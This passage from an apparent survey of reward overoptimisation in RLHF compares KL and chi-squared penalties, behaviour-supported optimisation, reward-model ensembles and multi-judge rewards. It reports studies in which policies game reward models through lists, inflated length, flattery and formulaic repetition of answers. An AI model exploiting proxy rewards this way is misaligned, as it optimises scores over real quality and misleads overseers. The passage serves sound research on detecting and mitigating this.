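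The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which might still improve true quality.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 points. The same divergence would allow best-of-N sampling with N above a million.

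The failure has therefore been proved possible but not observed. These tests date from 2024, cover two small models, and could not try every string. In the 2026 experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, a tuned KL penalty still improved policies at three sizes, which would be surprising if the policies could have exploited reward errors while incurring almost no penalty.

However, light tails alone do not make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues had found that true quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models depend on quality.

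An example based on one of theirs shows why independence matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The reward model perfectly scores responses more than one point from average, but its errors on the rest have a standard deviation of two points. To score 10, an excellent response must be 10 points above average, which happens less than once in 10²³ responses. A response one point above average needs an error of 9 points, which happens about three times in a million. Selecting for very high scores therefore picks ordinary responses with large errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

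Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with clipped profits, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalising the probability ratio itself

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the logarithm makes the penalty too weak. They use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which, apart from constants, averages the ratio itself. The policy then maximises

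E[r(x, y)] − β · E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the average in a KL penalty and 1,000 to the average in a χ² penalty.

There is a statistical reason for using this particular average. Call it C. It limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √(C × average squared error under π_ref)

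In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in a million by 100 points, the average squared error under the reference policy is 0.01. A policy that always writes the overrated response has C = 1,000,000, so the inequality allows an average error of 100 points, which is the policy's actual error. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 13.8. With β = 5, the optimal policy writes the overrated response about 11 times in a million under the χ² penalty and 99.8% of the time under a KL penalty.

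The χ² penalty also discourages a policy from exploiting many heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed row of the table, C is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so relying on more extreme responses raises the penalty instead of lowering it. This protection requires the average squared error under the reference policy to be finite, and for the heaviest tails it is infinite.

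Huang and colleagues built the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log z, where z is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability before training. It adjusts the policy until these scores predict the judges' choices. The new method, χPO, changes the score to β(z + log z). If true scores span one point and β is 0.1, the ideal policy under χPO makes a response at most roughly 11 times as likely as it was before training. Under a KL penalty, the limit is about 22,000 times.

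Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO's loss relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to

√(C\*/n)

where C\* is the chosen policy's average ratio. Like pessimism in offline RL, χPO therefore needs only single-policy coverage. In one of their constructed examples, DPO's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, whatever the value of β, while χPO's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million divides the first by 1.5 and the second by 10.

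The guarantee has several conditions:

- Both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.
- The judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true scores.
- The language model can represent the ideal policy.
- The scores implied by the policy stay within a known range.

The second condition assumes no label bias and the third assumes no misfit, so the theorem is about sampling error. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true scores. This factor is about 7 when the range is one point and about 22,000 when it is five. The value of β that gives the best bound depends on C\*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

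"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" tests χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and describes the results as preliminary. Its table shows win rates for two values of β and different numbers of passes through the comparisons.

| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
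| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), χPO and DPO differ by less than the margin of error. χPO's best result is hardly higher than DPO's, but χPO tolerates bad settings much better, which matters when nobody can measure true quality during training.

### Keeping to what the data support

Both penalties discourage the policy from making a rare response common, even if the reward model scores that response correctly. In offline RL, BEAR avoided this problem by allowing any action that was reasonably likely in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applied a similar rule to RLHF in 2025 with a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO).

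BSPO treats each token as an action. The reward model gets a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the responses it was trained on. If this output gives a token a probability of at least one in 10,000, the data count as supporting that token. The Bellman backup then becomes

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], if the data support token a

Q(s, a) ← a value below any the critic could otherwise predict, if they do not

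The average is over the current policy's next tokens. When the policy sometimes chooses an unsupported token, its low value also reduces the targets for the tokens before it, so the policy learns to avoid openings that tend to lead outside the data. The backup thus passes a deliberate underestimate from step to step, much as an offline critic can pass on an accidental overestimate. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the values are the same as those from an ordinary backup. In theory, each update then improves the policy until it is the best one that the data support. The proof assumes that the values are exact and the reward model's scores are correct.

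The team tested whether token support predicts a reward model's accuracy, treating a gold model's judgments as correct. When the policy's responses contained only supported tokens, the reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons with the initial policy's responses. When the responses contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%. It fell from 71.6% to 62.3% in one repeat run and from 74.8% to 59.0% in the other. This is direct evidence of extrapolation error, since the same reward model judged both groups.

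The main trial used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and proxies of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion. BSPO reached the highest gold score at every proxy size, and its gold score rose along with its proxy score. Most of the alternatives, including ensembles and PPO with a KL penalty, overoptimised. The policies that overoptimised produced many more unsupported tokens as their gold scores fell, while BSPO kept the number low.

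A second trial trained a reward model directly on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare responses. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial one.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This trial does not use the gold model, but it still has no human judges, so it cannot show whether people would have agreed. The team also assumes that the reward model learned people's preferences well and treats failures to do so as a separate problem. For example, a flattering sentence made of common words would pass the support test.

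Another weakness is that BSPO checks tokens one at a time. In the earlier 500-token example, every token could count as supported even though the whole response became 40 billion times as likely. The 75.9% accuracy suggests that this did little harm in the trial, but it could do more harm with longer responses or stronger optimisation.

### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

Uncertainty penalties change the score instead of restricting the policy. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models:

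- Take the average.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. The average rule ranks the first response higher, 2 to 1.5. Both cautious rules rank the second higher, because the first response's lowest score is 1, and its average minus half the variance of its scores is 0. The second response gets 1.5 under both rules.

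A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble consisted of five proxy reward models that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

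For best-of-N, with N up to 12,500, the two cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation. With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The averaging rule still overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only with an added KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. The ensemble's weaker penalty let the policy move further before its gold score fell.

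This is good evidence that an ensemble reduces errors that differ between models. Random label noise produces such errors fairly easily, because each model may fit the noise differently. The labels contained no systematic mistakes, though, so the experiment could not test how an ensemble affects them.

### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human comparisons. They trained reward models for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. In a third task, they rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source, using a dataset of factual judgments instead of preferences.

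The experiment separates variation due to pretraining from variation due to finetuning. At each of three model sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained each model five times on the labels with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. A "finetune ensemble" contains five reward models with the same pretraining, while a "pretrain ensemble" contains five with different pretraining.

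The models also needed a common zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. One model might rate every response to a prompt three points higher than another does, and this offset, rather than the response, could then determine which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

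The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Agreement between models fell further as RLHF changed the policy, especially under a weak KL penalty. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so comparing them reveals fewer of their errors.

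The table shows how often the best-of-N summary beat one from the initial policy. All results use the largest reward models, and each ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |

The pretrain ensemble lost 10% of comparisons, against 14.7% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human labels, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on these labels. It also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking under RLHF than the first judge's did. In the first judge's scores, overoptimisation was most common with single models and occurred with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement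 within the ensemble gave results similar to simple averaging.

Both 2023 studies found that ensembles help, so they are not direct opposites. One used synthetic labels and the other human labels, but they also differed in their models and in how they varied the KL penalty. Neither study used human judgements of the final responses. The finetune ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* resemble the only kind that the synthetic study tested. In the 2025 trials of BSPO, ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their seeds still overoptimised, which fits the less favourable of the two 2023 results.

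### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policy had learned during RLHF and that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- **Lists.** The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists when it trained against the pretrain ensemble or any of three of its five members. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists.
- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries became twice as long with the ensemble, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
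- **Missing detail.** Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers. This happened with every member of the ensemble.

The lists are the most informative case, because they appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. If the judges had liked lists for their own sake, lists should have been more common in the preferred answers. The more likely explanation is that several reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The equal shares do not completely rule out a preference, since the answers with lists may have been worse in other ways.

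The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the judges' choices gave some reason to reward length, but RLHF made the summaries far longer than those in the data. RLHF may have extrapolated a small human preference for length much too far.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models each fit a straight line to response length, as in the earlier example, with slopes that vary by 0.05 points per hundred words. They would all rate a 300-word response about two points above a 100-word one, with a spread of only 0.1 points. The true difference is −4 points, so each model is wrong by about 6 points even though the small spread indicates almost no uncertainty.

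The reward models in an ensemble may therefore agree on a mistake because they all learned it from the judges, or because they made the same guess about cases the judges did not cover. New comparisons from the same judges can correct only the second kind of mistake. So if an ensemble fails to catch reward hacking, this does not show that human preferences caused the hacking.

Keeping the policy near the data would not have done much to prevent the lists either. If the initial policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, raising that rate to 50% and changing nothing else would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.6 and raise C to only about 3.4. A support constraint would probably allow the lists too, because the tokens that begin them appear often enough in the data.

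### Four judges and a wrong answer

Models from different developers might share fewer errors. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with language models as judges. They trained a policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, but did not use those answers in the reward. The judge received each solution and a question asking whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "Yes".

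When the policy judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges, which were the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had learned patterns that most of the judges rewarded even when the answer was wrong.

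The judges had no human labels to learn from in this experiment. The reward contained no explicit penalty for disagreement, but averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities already penalizes strong disagreement heavily. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the reward is about −1.2, worse than the −0.7 from four judges at 50%. A policy can therefore gain little by raising three judges' probabilities while the fourth's stays near zero. The collapse suggests that varied models can share a weakness, in this case a tendency to answer "Yes".

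Showing the judge the true answers for a small share of prompts helped more than the extra judges did. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy never saw which prompts came with an answer, so it could not limit its exploitation of the judge to the others. This fits Afrin and Shihab's identification result that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every judge. The method also depends on having a few tasks with known answers that resemble the rest.

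### Asking the judges again

An offline RL method cannot collect more data without ceasing to be offline. If the hospital's records never show drug C in a certain state, someone would have to give it to a patient in that state to learn its effect. In RLHF, the policy can write the doubtful response and a judge can read it before anyone acts on it. The hospital could instead ask physicians about drug C, but its data would then include human judgments and any label bias in them.

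New labels help most when they cover responses the current policy writes. In the earlier example, optimisation with a KL coefficient of 1/3 raised the overrated response C from 0.1% of the policy's responses to 44%. If judges compare random pairs from the reference policy, about 1 in 1,000 comparisons is between C and the good response A. If the pairs come from the new policy, about 47 in 100 are, so a hundred new comparisons would almost certainly show that judges prefer A.

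Ackermann and colleagues mention this option but consider it slow and expensive, so they reweight the old comparisons instead. Because refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, they make many updates between refits.

They first illustrated this with a policy that chooses points on a plane. Ordinary PPO soon stopped improving because the reward model was accurate only near the initial policy's choices. Refitting the reward model after 200,000 samples, with no new labels, let the policy keep improving. They also report that, on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, the method performed significantly better than PPO, DPO and two related methods, one of which retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses without new human labels.

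The method's success suggests that misfit caused part of the original error, as the theory predicts. But reweighting can make sampling error worse. In the example with response C, 1,000 old comparisons would include about one between C and A, and reweighting would count it about 470 times. Judges choose A in 73% of such comparisons, but if the judge chose C in this one, reweighting would strengthen the reward model's mistake.

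Collecting new labels in repeated rounds avoids this problem, and it greatly reduced overoptimisation in the 2025 gold-model experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi. Huang and colleagues also cite several 2024 studies in which collecting labels during training reduced overoptimisation, but they note that this is often impractical.

New labels from the same human raters under the same conditions have the same bias. Suppose a policy's responses contain 100 faults of various kinds, and raters notice 80 of them. New labels can train the reward model to penalise those 80, and the policy may stop producing them. The responses are then better, but raters miss all 20 of the faults that remain. If any of these faults make a response more convincing, further optimisation will make them more common, and raters will approve them again in each new round of labelling.

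More thumbs-up ratings would probably not have corrected GPT-4o's flattery either, because new labels reduce label bias only if they come from different raters or a different rating method.

### Which errors each remedy reaches

None of these trials tested a remedy for compounding, since they all gave one score to each complete response. The compounding column in the table therefore applies only to tasks that train a bootstrapped critic, and its entries come from offline RL or follow from how the method works. The last row, training a critic only on recorded actions, is there for comparison. A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference can also limit how far the policy exploits biased labels, but it doesn't remove the bias.

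| Remedy | Sampling error | Extrapolation error | Compounding | Label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits exploitation, unless errors are heavy-tailed | Limits it near the reference policy | Reduces it by keeping backups near the data | Limits exploitation only |
| χ² penalty | Limits it, with a guarantee under strong assumptions | Limits it more strictly than KL | Not tested in these trials | Limits exploitation only |
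| Support constraint | Little effect on supported responses | Reduced it in gold-model trials | Keeps unsupported actions from raising targets | No effect on biased scores for supported responses |
| Ensemble, with or without a disagreement penalty | Reduces it | Reduces it only where models differ | Stabilised critics' values in 2019, but did not keep the policy near the data | No effect if all models learn the same bias |
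| Reweighting old comparisons | May increase it | Reduces misfit on the policy's responses | No effect | No effect |
| Fresh labels from the same raters | Reduces it | Reduces it where the policy now is | No direct effect, though fresh attempts can correct a critic | No effect, and the remaining faults are harder to see |
| Known answers for some prompts | Reduces it on those prompts | Reduced exploitation of AI judges | No effect | Reduces it where answers can be checked |
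| One-step critic training | Stops repeated exploitation of the same errors | Keeps unfamiliar actions out of the targets | Removes most of it | No effect |
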